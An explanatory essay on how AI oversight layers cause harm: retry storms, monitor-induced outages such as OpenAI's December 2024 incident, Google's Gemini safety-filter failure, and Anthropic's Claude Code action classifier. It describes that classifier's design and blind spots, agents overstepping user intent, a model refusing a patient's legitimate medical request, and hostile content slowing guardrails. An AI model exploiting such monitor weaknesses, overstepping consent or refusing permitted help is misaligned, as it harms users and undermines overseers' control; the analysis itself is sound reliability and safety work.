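# When AI Oversight Causes the Harm: Retry Storms, Alert Floods, Wrongful Blocks and Runaway Repair Loops

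## What it means for oversight to cause the harm

On 11 December 2024, OpenAI switched on a new monitoring service to help make its systems more reliable. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, the service overloaded the software that manages the company's servers, and OpenAI took more than four hours to fully restore ChatGPT and its other products.

In medicine, an iatrogenic illness or injury is one caused by treatment. The word comes from the Greek for "brought forth by a healer", and it covers the expected side effects of a well-chosen drug as well as a surgeon's mistake. An iatrogenic failure in an AI system is harm that a protective measure causes and that would have been smaller or absent without it. These measures are the system's oversight layers, meaning any components that watch, filter, approve, retry or repair its work.

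Under the definition, oversight causes harm in an incident if the harm would disappear or shrink without the oversight layer and with everything else unchanged. The December 2024 outage is easy to judge. OpenAI traced it to the configuration of the new service and ruled out a security incident or a product launch as causes, so without the service the outage presumably would not have happened. Most cases are harder, because the layer usually prevents some harm as well, and because people behave differently when they know it is there.

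### The parts of an oversight layer

Much of the oversight that companies now build is for AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, adapt as it works through tasks with several uncertain steps, and act on its environment with little or no human oversight. A chatbot that only answers questions produces text, while an agent also issues tool calls, which are structured requests for a surrounding program to do things such as run a command, fetch a web page or delete a file. Designers often place their checks at the tool call because a mistaken deletion takes effect at once, whereas a reader can ignore a mistaken sentence.

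An oversight layer repeats a cycle of observing, judging and acting. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, has a well-documented example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second AI model, instead of the user, decides whether the riskier tool calls can run. This second model is a classifier, which sorts each of those calls into "allow" or "block".

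The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own explanations, so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into approval, and tool results, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the ID up or made it up.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast pass that gives only a yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Only the calls it flags go on to a second pass, in which the classifier reasons through the case before deciding.

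The layer then lets approved calls run and returns blocked calls to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the job. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the program stops the agent and turns to a person, or ends the process if no person is present. A separate probe scans incoming material for planted instructions and attaches a warning to anything suspicious before letting it through. Other oversight layers can resend a failed request, repair a damaged file, restart a server, or wake an engineer.

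The agent's next attempt is a new tool call, which the classifier also evaluates, so the layer's input in the second round depends partly on its action in the first. This is normal in such systems. Bengio and colleagues define control as monitoring a system and intervening where needed, "often in a feedback loop".

A monitor observes and reports, while a guardrail inspects an input, an output or a proposed action and allows or blocks it. Anthropic's classifier is a guardrail. It is also an in-path check, because the tool call has to wait for it to finish. OpenAI's new service of December 2024 was a monitor that couldn't block anything, but it still brought the products down. Monitoring uses resources, so a component can do damage without making any decision about what to allow.

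Guardrails make two kinds of error: false positives, where they flag something harmless, and false negatives, where they let something harmful through. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real work. The fast first pass flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls, and 0.4% were still stopped after the second pass. The second pass was more lenient, so it also let more harmful actions through. Among 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% after the first pass to 17% after both.

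### Missed harm, tolerable cost and harm the layer creates

The 17% is a record of missed harm. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous operation and then wrongly found consent for it in something the user had said. A request to clean up a set of proposed code changes, for example, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Suppose the agent does so and the classifier lets it pass. Take the classifier away and the agent overwrites the history all the same. The layer has failed at its job, perhaps badly, but it has not caused the loss. (With only 52 cases the figure is loose: the true miss rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about one in ten to three in ten.)

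The 0.4% false positive rate is mostly tolerable. Anthropic reports that a false positive leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. Strictly, the test counts the delay as harm caused by the oversight layer, since there would have been no delay without the classifier. But the delay isn't a failure, because it is small and the classifier blocked roughly five out of six dangerous actions on Anthropic's test set.

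The test identifies who or what caused a particular harm, but deciding whether to keep the oversight layer requires adding up its effects across all incidents. A guardrail that stops a hundred data leaks a year and causes one outage may be well worth running, but the outage is still an iatrogenic failure that its owners should want to prevent.

The remaining category is harm that the layer creates or enlarges. In OpenAI's outage, the layer created the harm without any earlier fault. Enlarged harm is harder to recognise because something else did go wrong first. For example, one server fails, the recovery system overreacts, and a fault that would have affected a few users affects everyone. Without the recovery system, the original harm would still have happened, but an investigator who stops at the first fault will miss the larger part of the cause.

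Any judgment about whether oversight caused a harm should also specify the alternative, because "without the layer" could mean having no checks or keeping the checks that the layer replaced. Anthropic notes that a 17% miss rate is a substantial improvement for users who had been running the agent with no checks, and arguably a step backwards for those who had been reading every command carefully. Suppose a company replaces careful reviewers with a classifier, and the project's history is then lost. Having no checks would not have saved the history, but keeping the reviewers might have. If so, the harm came from replacing them.

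Keeping everything else as it was can also mislead. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) draws on traffic research that associated compulsory seat belts with more aggressive driving, which offset part of the protection. A team that trusts its guardrail may likewise give an agent access to systems it would otherwise have kept closed. If the guardrail is then removed while the access stays open, matters get worse, so the guardrail appears not to have caused the harm. But the team might never have widened the access if the guardrail hadn't existed. Where people have had time to adjust to a layer of oversight, it is better to ask how they would have behaved if it had never been there.

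### When one correction causes another

An oversight layer observes the results of its own actions, so one correction can cause another. The process dies out if each correction causes, on average, fewer than one further correction, and grows if the average is above one.

Let r be the average number of further corrections that each correction causes. One initial correction then leads on average to r more, those lead to r² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + r + r² + r³ + …. When r is below one, this sum is 1/(1 − r), so a single correction becomes two in all at r = 0.5 and ten at r = 0.9. If r rises only slightly further, to 1.1, the total grows without limit. The twentieth further round alone adds nearly seven corrections, bringing the total to about 64, and the growth continues until something outside the process stops it, such as a fixed limit, an engineer, or the machines running out of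 capacity.

For a guardrail around an agent, r is the number of new attempts that each block provokes, multiplied by the chance that the guardrail blocks each attempt. Suppose the agent makes one new attempt per block. If false positives were random, at a rate of 0.4%, almost every chain would end after one retry. But errors are seldom random. A classifier that is wrong about what the user authorised will probably be wrong on the second attempt too. If each retry has a 90% chance of being blocked, the average chain runs to ten blocks. If the agent answers each block with two alternatives, each with a 60% chance of being blocked, r is 1.2 and the blocks multiply. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why Anthropic's limit of three consecutive denials is useful. The limit ends a run of repeated refusals whatever the value of r, so nobody has to know r beforehand.

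It is hard to know beforehand in any case, because r can change with conditions. An overloaded server fails more requests, and each failure may prompt another retry, so a layer that is stable on a quiet day can cross the threshold on a busy one.

Fukui's companion paper, also titled *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (2026), gives an example from simulated groups of AI agents, in which the same content filter fired more often when its censorship was invisible than when it was visible. Fukui interprets this to mean that "the filter creates the conditions that activate the filter". The result also fits a simpler explanation, that agents avoid triggering a filter when they can see it working. A higher firing rate alone does not show that each intervention led to more than one further intervention.

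### Four routes to harm

Each part of the cycle can do damage, and the damage takes four main routes.

The first is added load. Measurements, checks and retries use processors, memory and network connections, often the same ones that the service needs for its users. This load can cause harm without any wrong judgement. OpenAI's monitoring service was collecting measurements as its designers intended, and the volume of its requests caused the harm.

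Most people think of oversight causing harm through wrong action. The oversight layer misjudges the situation and acts on that misjudgment, for example by restarting a healthy server or deleting a resource that someone is using. Even a mild guardrail can cause harm this way. When Claude Code runs with no person present, three false positives in a row end the process, and the user comes back to an unfinished task.

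Oversight can also cause harm by withholding help, as when a guardrail blocks a legitimate request that a person or program depended on, or a model refuses one. This harm is easy to overlook because the log shows that the check worked and the action never happened. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) documents a model that gave a doctor a schedule for tapering a sedative but refused to give one to a patient with ten days of pills left.

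The last way oversight causes harm is by overloading people. Approval prompts and alerts draw on limited human attention, and too many of them cause approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Under the counterfactual test, the prompts as a whole still protect a little, because without them all the dangerous commands would run. The needless prompts cause the harm by using up the attention that the important ones require.

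The routes reinforce each other. A wrongful block causes retries, the retries add load, the load triggers alerts, and the alerts take up the time of the engineer who could have lifted the block.

### The word in AI research

In 2026, AI researchers began using the term "iatrogenesis", meaning harm caused by treatment, in paper titles and experiments. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, observes that writers on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, had until then used the word mainly as a metaphor. Fukui applied it to an experiment in which safety instructions reduced group dysfunction among simulated agents in English but increased it in Japanese. Gringras used "iatrogenic" to describe cases where a model withholds medical information it has.

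Fukui's claim is broader than the definition above. It follows the social critic Ivan Illich, who in the 1970s described two levels of medical harm beyond direct injury by treatment: growing dependence on medical institutions, and the loss of a society's own ways of coping with suffering. On this view, the harm is part of how alignment works rather than a side effect. The counterfactual test is hard to apply to such a broad claim because nobody can remove an institution and keep the rest of society the same. The test works best for direct injury, which includes server outages and wrongful blocks.

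The argument in *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) is different but easily confused with this one. It holds that if a disastrous AI failure is certain, and more powerful systems fail more destructively, then safety measures that postpone the first failure make it worse, just as chalk makes a doomed climber's fall worse by helping the climber get higher. In that argument, the measures succeed, and the damage comes from the power the system gains in the meantime. In an iatrogenic failure, the measure itself does the damage, whether or not the system ever becomes more powerful.

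## How retries multiply load and keep an outage going

The simplest repair an oversight layer can make is a retry, which means sending a failed request again. This usually works so well that the user never notices a fault. During an overload, however, retries add work to a system that already has too much, and can keep it down long after the original fault is gone.

### When trying again helps

Suppose a service fails one request in a hundred at random. If the client (the program making the request) retries each failed request once, both attempts fail only once in 10,000 requests. This raises the availability the client experiences from 99% to 99.99%, as Ghadge calculates in *Retry Strategies in Distributed Systems* (2024). More generally, if each attempt fails with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability p^k. A single retry adds only about 1% to the load, because the client sends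 it only when the first request fails.

This arithmetic holds for faults that are independent of one another and soon pass, such as a lost packet or a single server restarting. It does not hold when every attempt fails for the same reason, as when an agent repeatedly requests a file that does not exist. *ChromaFlow* (2026), an evaluation of agents that use tools, notes that such retries use up budget and time without giving the model any new evidence.

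Retries do more harm when a server is overloaded than when a file is missing, because they add to the load that caused the failure. An overloaded server answers late, so clients stop waiting and send their requests again. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* gives the example of a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100, an excess of 1%. It rejects 100 requests, and clients resend them a second later along with 10,100 new ones. The load rises to 10,200, then 10,300, and so on.

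Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* compares retries to a powerful medicine, useful in the right dose and damaging in excess. A client can rarely tell whether a retry will help or do harm. Often it knows only that its request timed out, meaning that no reply came within the time it was set to wait. That can happen because one packet was lost or because thousands of requests are stuck in a queue.

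### How layers multiply the attempts

Load amplification is the number of units of work that one original request causes. If a client makes up to k attempts and each fails with probability p, it makes 1 + p + p² + … + p^(k−1) attempts on average. This sum has the same form as the one for chains of corrections, with p in place of r and a cut-off after k terms. With up to three attempts, the amplification is 1.01 when 1% of attempts fail and 3 when all of them do.

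Most requests pass through several programs, and each may retry failed calls. Suppose a web page calls an application, the application calls a backend, and the backend queries a database, with up to three attempts at each step. If the database fails every query, the backend sends three before it reports a failure. The application calls the backend three times, which produces nine queries, and the web page calls the application three times, which produces 27.

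Making k attempts at each of n layers produces up to k^n attempts at the bottom. Google gives the example of four attempts at each of three layers, which produces 64, and Amazon gives the example of three attempts at each of five layers, which produces 243.

The multiplication hardly shows until nearly everything is failing. If attempts at the bottom fail independently, three layers of three attempts behave like a single client with 27 attempts:

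| Share of attempts that fail | Average load, one layer of three attempts | Average load, three layers of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 2.71 | 9.42 |
| 100% | 3 | 27 |

A team can therefore run nested retries for years with about one percent extra load, and first see them multiply load by 27 during an outage.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

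The extra load can outlast the fault that caused it. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of overload and calls it a metastable failure. A trigger pushes the system into overload, and a feedback loop keeps it there after the trigger has gone.

In their example, a database copes as long as it receives fewer than 300 queries a second. Users generate 280, and the application retries each failed query once. When a fault interrupts the service for ten seconds, queries time out and the application retries them, which doubles the load to 560 queries a second. That is far more than the database can handle, so even after the fault ends, queries keep timing out, the application keeps retrying them, and the database stays down. It recovers only if users generate fewer than 150 queries a second, which keeps the total below 300 even with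 retries.

Below 150 queries a second, the database is in a stable state and recovers from any temporary overload. Between 150 and 300, it is in a vulnerable state: it works normally, but a large enough trigger will push it into the failed state, in which it is fully busy and does almost no useful work. At 280, the database was 130 queries a second above the stable limit, though it appeared to have a margin of 20.

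Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, calculate the stable limit when retries are the only feedback by dividing normal capacity by the largest possible amplification. For a normal capacity of 300, one retry gives a limit of 300 / 2 = 150. Three attempts in all lower it to 100, and three layers of three attempts lower it to about 11. If clients retry without limit, no load is safe. Companies still run their systems in the vulnerable state, because staying below the stable limit would mean leaving half or more of their machines idle.

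A retry budget, which caps retries at a fixed share of first attempts, raises the stable limit. For the database in the example to recover, that share must be less than its spare capacity divided by its load, which is 20 / 280, or about 7%. With a 10% budget, the database receives 280 × 1.10 = 308 queries a second and stays down, while with a 5% budget it receives 294 and recovers.

Recovery can also be slow. If the ten-second fault leaves 2,800 queries waiting, a database with room for 6 extra queries a second needs almost eight minutes to clear them. Without retries, it would have room for 20 and clear them in under two and a half minutes.

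### The pattern in real outages

Engineers already had names such as "retry storm" and "death spiral" for failures of this kind. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, since specialists in control systems and operations research knew such problems well. Still, a shared description made it possible to search for them systematically.

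Huang and colleagues did so by reading hundreds of public incident reports from cloud providers and smaller companies. They looked for a temporary trigger, a process that amplified the work and kept the system overloaded afterwards, and typical fixes such as cutting the load. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter. Retries were the most common sustaining process in the public cases, at work in more than half. At least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade fit the pattern, and retries helped sustain all four. In October 2025, a queue of server leases collapsed in a similar way during another large AWS outage.

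The reports varied in detail, so the researchers had to rely on judgment and marked several cases as only plausible. Companies also tend to write public reports about severe failures, so the study cannot show how often an overload fades on its own. It is still good evidence that metastable failures cause some of the worst outages.

Huang and colleagues extended the theory based on these cases. A trigger can raise the load, as when a celebrity posts a baby picture, or reduce capacity, as when a rack of servers fails. The feedback can also raise the load, as retries do, or reduce capacity.

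The Twitter case shows how capacity can shrink. The trigger was a precaution, a load test that engineers ran on a busy day. Requests began to queue, and because waiting requests occupy memory, the software spent more time on garbage collection, which finds and frees memory that a program no longer needs. That left less processor time for the requests, so they slowed down and the queue grew. The load peaked about 48 minutes into the recording, and operators began cutting it at 83 minutes. By the time of a second round of cuts, the load was more than 20% lower than before the peak, yet the queue was over 50% longer and the success rate was still falling. The incident never became an outage, but only a restart ended it.

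Huang and colleagues also reproduced a retry-driven failure in MongoDB, a widely used database. Their client waited three seconds for each answer and retried up to four times. When they cut the main server's processor capacity by 80% for ten seconds, attempted requests rose to about 20,000 a second, roughly three times the normal load. Successful requests fell from 6,200 to 600 a second and did not recover during the 500-second run. The database did recover when the cut was 78% instead of 80%, when it lasted nine seconds instead of ten, or when the normal load was about 30% lower.

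An operator is unlikely to find boundaries this sharp by guesswork. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) propose using simple mathematical models to narrow down the dangerous settings, then testing those in simulations and emulated services. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, arrival rates and retry policies permit retry storms.

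Misreading the cause of an outage can make the next one more likely. After a 2014 failure of SimpleDB, an AWS database, engineers concluded that its storage servers had stopped retrying requests to an overloaded locking service too soon, and decided that they should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries strengthen the feedback. About a year later, a different AWS database failed when its storage servers kept retrying. At Spotify, engineers responded to one retry storm by logging more detail about failed requests. During the next storm, the extra logging added work to every retry.

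### Model calls and agent frameworks

Each call to an AI model takes a lot of time and computation, so a short burst of calls can leave a long queue, and each abandoned attempt wastes a lot of work. The best measurements come from *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026), in which Zhang and Wang deliberately overloaded vLLM, a program that serves language models. On one high-end graphics processor, a small model could handle about 2.8 calls a second, each with a prompt of around 12,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes).

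Zhang and Wang sent calls to a server at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, and then returned to 60% for twelve minutes. The client abandoned each attempt after two minutes. Service recovered eight or nine minutes after the burst when the client didn't retry, but when it retried up to three times, it received no answer to any call made in those twelve minutes. Each call became four attempts, which raised the load from 60% of capacity to 240%. The server was completing work at 95–98% of its capacity, but nearly all of it was for attempts the client had already abandoned.

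A smaller burst, at 1.5 times capacity, left a backlog of about 54 seconds, well within the two-minute limit, and all three models tested recovered despite the retries. The large burst left about 182 seconds of work, so new calls were certain to time out and the loop began.

Zhang and Wang found that stopping work on a call as soon as the client gave up did not restore service while clients kept retrying. Only 12–38% of the calls that arrived after the burst got an answer. Their traces suggest that calls failed because each retry joined the back of the queue and waited almost two minutes. The server typically started on a retry less than half a second before its time ran out, then cancelled the work, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. In the traced runs, 79–85% of the prompt processing went to attempts that the server later cancelled.

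The server's own monitoring missed a third to a half of the prompt processing because it counts a prompt only when the first word of the answer appears. An operator or automatic scaling system that relied on this count would have underestimated the load.

These experiments used artificial traffic, one type of processor and one version of vLLM. If clients had longer time limits, the same loop would start only with a longer backlog, about ten minutes for a ten-minute limit.

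AI agents can also produce the kind of feedback that reduces capacity. A server caches the processed form of recent prompts so it doesn't have to reprocess an agent's whole history at every step. According to *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (2026), a burst of agents can overfill this cache. Each agent then takes longer to finish, so more agents are active at once and compete for the cache. The slowdown can persist at a load the server would otherwise handle.

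Agent software often has several layers of retries. Zhang and Wang note that OpenAI's Python software kit retries twice by default. Spring AI, a framework for Java programs, retries three times, and *Consistent LLM Call Handling Across Java Frameworks* (2026) warns that a programmer who adds a retry policy around it puts one retry loop inside another. Many companies also send their calls through a gateway, a shared program between their applications and the model provider, which may retry as well. With four attempts in the framework, three in the programmer's policy and three in the gateway, one request could lead to 36 model calls.

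The layers do not always multiply so neatly. An agent system described in *LongSearchEval* (2026) has a retry setting of 5 for model requests, up to three attempts to recover from a malformed response, two attempts for a failed process and three resumptions from a saved checkpoint. Resuming from a checkpoint repeats less work than starting again. The system doesn't automatically retry failed web searches, but reports the error to the agent. If the agent then searches again, it adds another layer of retries, limited only by the number of steps it may take.

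Validators add another layer of retries. They check a model's output and request a new one if it has the wrong format or breaks a policy. If 5% of outputs fail, the extra load is trivial. But if a model update changes the format slightly and every output fails, a service that allows three attempts would see its load rise from 60% of capacity to 180%, even though the model and the servers are working normally. The new requests are often longer too, because they include the rejected output. These figures are illustrative. Nobody appears to have published measurements of validators overloading a live service, so for now the evidence is anecdotal.

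An agent's retries are also less independent than the basic arithmetic assumes. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) cites a survey by the monitoring company Datadog in which 5% of model calls returned errors. If those errors were independent, three attempts would almost always be enough. But an agent usually keeps its failed attempts in its context, the text the model reads before each step, and they can mislead the next attempt. In the paper's mathematical model, clearing the context before retrying reduces the number of attempts needed.

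Evidence on retry storms across several model providers is thin. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in AI services, describes a stress test in which connection errors cascaded while traffic was moving to a backup provider. In a small accompanying simulation, 100 requests switch at once to a provider that accepts 15 a minute. Neither gives traffic figures from a real outage.

When servers scale up automatically, retries may cause a large bill instead of an outage. *RetryGuard* (2025) shows this for ordinary cloud services whose default retry settings work badly together.

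Agents may also retry an action that has already succeeded if the reply got lost. If an agent's payment request times out and it tries again, the customer may pay twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested a rule that makes the agent check the outcome before it retries, and found far fewer duplicate actions. Amazon recommends making such operations idempotent, meaning that repeating a request has no further effect.

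### What each remedy does to the load

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. This lowers the load temporarily by delaying retries, which helps with a brief spike. But Brooker explains in *What is Backoff For?* (2022) that it often leaves the total work unchanged. If a million people each visit a website once a day, delaying one visitor's retry does not delay anyone else's visit.

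Backoff does reduce the total when a limited number of clients each wait for one request to finish before sending the next. An agent waiting for its model's reply is this kind of client. A company that starts a new agent for every incoming task is more like the website, because new agents keep arriving no matter how long the others wait.

Jitter adds a random amount to each wait. If 1,000 clients fail together and all retry exactly one second later, they cause a second spike. If jitter spreads those retries over ten seconds, they average 100 a second. The total is still 1,000, so jitter can't make up for missing capacity. In the FailureAtlas simulation, even perfectly spaced requests would take more than six minutes to get through a limit of 15 a minute.

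Retrying at only one layer reduces the maximum from k^n to k, so 27 becomes 3. Amazon generally does this for operations that use few resources. But a retry at the top may repeat work that already succeeded in lower layers. If an agent's last model call fails, restarting the whole task could mean paying for dozens of calls again, so it makes more sense to retry only that call.

A retry budget limits the amplification at one layer to a factor of 1 plus the budget. In Ghadge's example, a service sends 5,000 requests a second with a 2% budget, so a failure downstream adds at most 100 retries a second. Amplification still multiplies across layers, but three layers with 10% budgets increase load by a factor of at most 1.33. The limit changes slightly with the definition of the budget. Conference slides from USENIX (2018) count the 10% as a share of all outgoing requests, which would allow 311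 queries a second in the database example, compared with 308 for a share of first attempts.

Many retry budgets use a token bucket, a counter that goes down with each retry and refills slowly. The client can retry freely while failures are rare, but once the bucket is empty, the client can retry only at the refill rate. AWS added a token bucket to its software development kits in 2016.

Zhang and Wang's server recovered with a 10% retry budget, the same figure that fails in the database example. Their server was running at 60% of capacity, so retries within the budget raised the load to just 66%, while the database was already at 93%. The budget did little for calls made during the burst, about half of which got an answer, much the same as with no control.

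Zhang and Wang got better results with coalescing, which connects each retry to the work already under way for the same call. Retries then added no new work, and every call got an answer, though some came late. Coalescing requires the server to keep working on a call after the client leaves. When the server cancelled calls as soon as the client left, retries had no work to join and service did not recover. Delaying cancellation by ten seconds solved the problem.

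Passing a request's deadline from server to server reduces the work spent on attempts that can't finish in time, but it doesn't reduce the number of attempts. In Google's example, a request starts with 30 seconds. The first server uses 7 and passes it on with 23 left, and the second uses 4 and passes it on with 19. Any server can then drop a request whose time has run out. But the cancellation experiment shows that a server can drop expired work promptly and still spend most of its time on attempts that are about to expire.

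Load shedding means refusing some requests early, before they use much computing power, so that the rest can succeed. Over half of the outages that Huang and colleagues studied required load shedding or something similar. To end a metastable failure, operators may have to cut the load far below normal. Google describes a service that starts crashing at 11,000 requests a second. If only a tenth of its servers are still healthy, the load may have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the others can restart and stay up.

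Recovery also depends on which work is refused. When Zhang and Wang limited vLLM's queue to 100 calls, service recovered quickly, but only 41% of the calls from the burst got an answer, compared with 52% with no control. When they put a similar limit in a separate program in front of the server and served the newest calls first, more than 93% got an answer. The newest calls still had time left when the oldest were about to expire. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* reports that when agents competed over a cache, suspending some work in progress restored normal speed far more reliably than turning away new work.

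A circuit breaker stops further attempts after a set number or rate of failures. One example is the rule that stops Claude Code's agent after three denials in a row. In cloud services, a client's circuit breaker typically blocks all calls to a failing service for a time, so the client adds no load and the service can clear its queue.

Large systems often fail only in part, however, and Brooker argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (2022) that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. For example, a database might divide its users by name among three servers, and a rush of users with names from A to H might overload one of them. If the breaker trips, it also cuts off users of the two healthy servers, but until it trips it gives no protection. The same can happen when one of a provider's AI models is overloaded and the others are fine. Separate breakers for each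 part might help, but clients seldom know enough about how a provider divides its work to set them up correctly.

The breaker could instead stop only retries. First attempts would still go through, so Jane and Tracy would keep their access, and the overloaded server would receive no more than its original load. If that load alone is too high, the server would still have to shed some of it.

Brooker tested this version in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), using a simulation with 100 clients. It removed the extra load at high failure rates, but the breakers tripped at about half the intended failure rate because each client estimated that rate from its own small sample of requests. When the same traffic was divided among more clients, the breakers tripped too early even more often. Token buckets had the opposite problem because each new client started with a full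 bucket and seldom emptied it, which left retries almost unlimited. Agents that start up, make a few dozen calls and shut down have the same problem. A limit for them works better in a shared gateway that handles all their calls, which is how Zhang and Wang set up their retry budget.

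## Monitors and filters that overload or break the service they protect

Monitors and filters can bring down a working service because they run all the time, whereas retries start only after a request fails.

### How a monitor overloaded OpenAI's servers

OpenAI runs its products on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of servers, called nodes, that a program called Kubernetes manages together. In every cluster, the data plane does the work for users, such as running the models, while the control plane starts and stops programs and tracks where each one is running. Engineers and other programs send commands to the control plane through its API servers.

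The monitoring service that OpenAI deployed in December 2024 collected detailed measurements of the control plane. According to OpenAI, the service's configuration made every node run resource-intensive operations on the API servers, and each operation used more resources in a larger cluster. The total load therefore grew much faster than the cluster.

In *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, Mauskop (2024), who works at Render, a cloud hosting company that has had the same problem, explains how this commonly happens. A monitoring service usually runs one copy on each node, and each copy may start by requesting a list of the programs on its own node. Kubernetes does not index programs by node, so it reads the records for the whole cluster and picks out the few that match. The API server can answer from memory instead, but developers can easily bypass this by accident.

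Suppose each node runs 20 programs and one copy of the monitor. In a cluster of 50 nodes, each copy causes 1,000 records to be read, or 50,000 in total. In a cluster of 2,000 nodes, each copy causes 40,000 reads, or 80 million in total, which is 1,600 times as many reads for 40 times as many nodes.

OpenAI tested the monitor on a staging cluster, a practice version of the live system, on 10 December and saw no problem, because the overload appeared only above a certain cluster size. The engineers had worried that the monitor might use too many resources, so they measured its processor and memory use and tuned it for each cluster, but they did not estimate the load it would place on the API servers.

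A second safeguard then hid the damage. Programs find one another through DNS, a directory that turns names into network addresses, and OpenAI's DNS depended on the control plane. Each node kept copies of recent answers, so programs could still reach one another after the control plane failed. The rollout continued while the copies expired over about 20 minutes.

Engineers merged the change at 2:23 pm Pacific time on 11 December, and it reached the clusters between 2:51 and 3:20. Alerts fired at 3:13. Engineers had identified the cause by 3:16, when customers first felt a minor effect. The disruption peaked at 3:40. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 and the last at 7:38.

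Engineers diagnosed the problem in about three minutes, but the repair took more than four hours because they had to remove the monitor by sending a command to the control plane, which was too busy to accept it. Because the addresses had expired, programs were also sending many more requests to DNS, which added to the load on the control plane. Engineers shrank the clusters, blocked network access to the administrative interface to stop new requests, and gave the API servers more capacity, all at the same time. They eventually regained enough control to delete the monitor, although some clusters stayed slow because many services were downloading what they needed at once.

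OpenAI announced five preventive measures:

- It would roll out all infrastructure changes in phases and monitor the clusters as well as the services running on them.
- It would deliberately inject faults, including bad changes and the loss of the control plane, to test how the system copes.
- It would build emergency access to the control plane that works under any load.
- It would end the data plane's dependence on the control plane for finding addresses.
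- It would speed up recovery with better caching, limits on start-up traffic and regular drills in replacing a whole cluster.

Render's experience supports the fourth measure. In January 2022 one of its control planes became overloaded, and engineers rebooted the machines it ran on. Render's DNS servers ran on the same machines and could not restart without a working API server, so applications that had been running normally began to fail. Render then moved DNS to other nodes. In May 2024 a monitoring service overwhelmed several of Render's control planes at once, but customers' applications kept running.

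Mauskop, an outsider, guesses that OpenAI's DNS servers also shared machines with the control plane, because a common installation tool puts them there by default. The two Render incidents are a useful comparison because they suggest that a company can survive this kind of overload even if it fails to prevent it.

### Why a small slowdown in a guardrail can stop everyone

A monitor can usually stop working without users noticing. When an in-path check stops, so does everything that waits for it.

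A safety filter failure disrupted Google's Gemini models on 27 February 2026. Google's report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026), attributes the failure to a configuration change in the safety filtering service that supports all Gemini models. Certain requests triggered a fault that reduced the filter's capacity, and business customers received overload errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google Cloud (2026) also listed disruption to products built on Gemini, including its own support agent. Engineers ended the outage by restoring the old configuration and adding capacity to the filter.

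Many customers received error 429, which normally means the sender has made too many requests. A customer who believed the error would have looked for the fault in its own traffic.

Google does not say how busy the filter was beforehand, but queueing arithmetic shows why a modest loss of capacity can do so much harm. A guardrail's utilisation is the share of time it spends working. For a guardrail that handles one check at a time, this is the arrival rate multiplied by the mean checking time. If agents send 80 tool calls a second and each check takes 10 milliseconds, utilisation is 80 × 0.010 = 0.8.

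That leaves the guardrail idle a fifth of the time, but calls still have to wait because they arrive irregularly. The guardrail can't check calls before they arrive, so it can clear the queue from a burst only with the spare capacity it has afterwards. If calls arrive at random and every check takes the same time s, the average wait at utilisation ρ is ρs / (2(1 − ρ)). In the example, that is 20 milliseconds at a utilisation of 0.8, 45 at 0.9 and about 500 at 0.99. At 1, the guardrail has no spare capacity, so the queue keeps growing for as long as the load lasts.

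Now suppose that 2% of checks take 130 milliseconds and the rest still take 10. The mean checking time rises only to 12.4 milliseconds, but this pushes utilisation to 0.992, and the average wait rises from 20 milliseconds to about 2.2 seconds. Every agent that shares the guardrail waits, including those whose own calls take 10 milliseconds to check.

The wait grows so much because long checks use up spare capacity and hold up whatever is behind them. The general formula for the average wait is λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)), where λ is the arrival rate and E[S²] is the average of the squared checking time. Squaring gives long checks extra weight, so in this example the longest 2% of checks account for more than three quarters of E[S²].

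If the share of slow checks rises slightly, to about 2.1%, utilisation reaches 1. At 3%, the guardrail falls behind by more than six checks a second, and after ten minutes a new call waits nearly a minute. A guardrail that normally runs at a utilisation of 0.5 would saturate when about 8% of checks were slow, and one that runs at 0.9 would saturate at less than 1%. Guardrails that run many checks in parallel have shorter waits at moderate load, but they also fall behind once utilisation passes 1.

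Long documents and difficult cases can slow checks down, and so can attacks. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile content can make guardrails that reason in text produce 13 to 63 times as much output as usual.

Designers can reduce utilisation by sending fewer calls to the guardrail or by making the average check faster. Anthropic does both in Claude Code. Claude Code skips the classifier for a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file reading and text search. For most other calls, the classifier runs only a quick first pass and not the slow second one.

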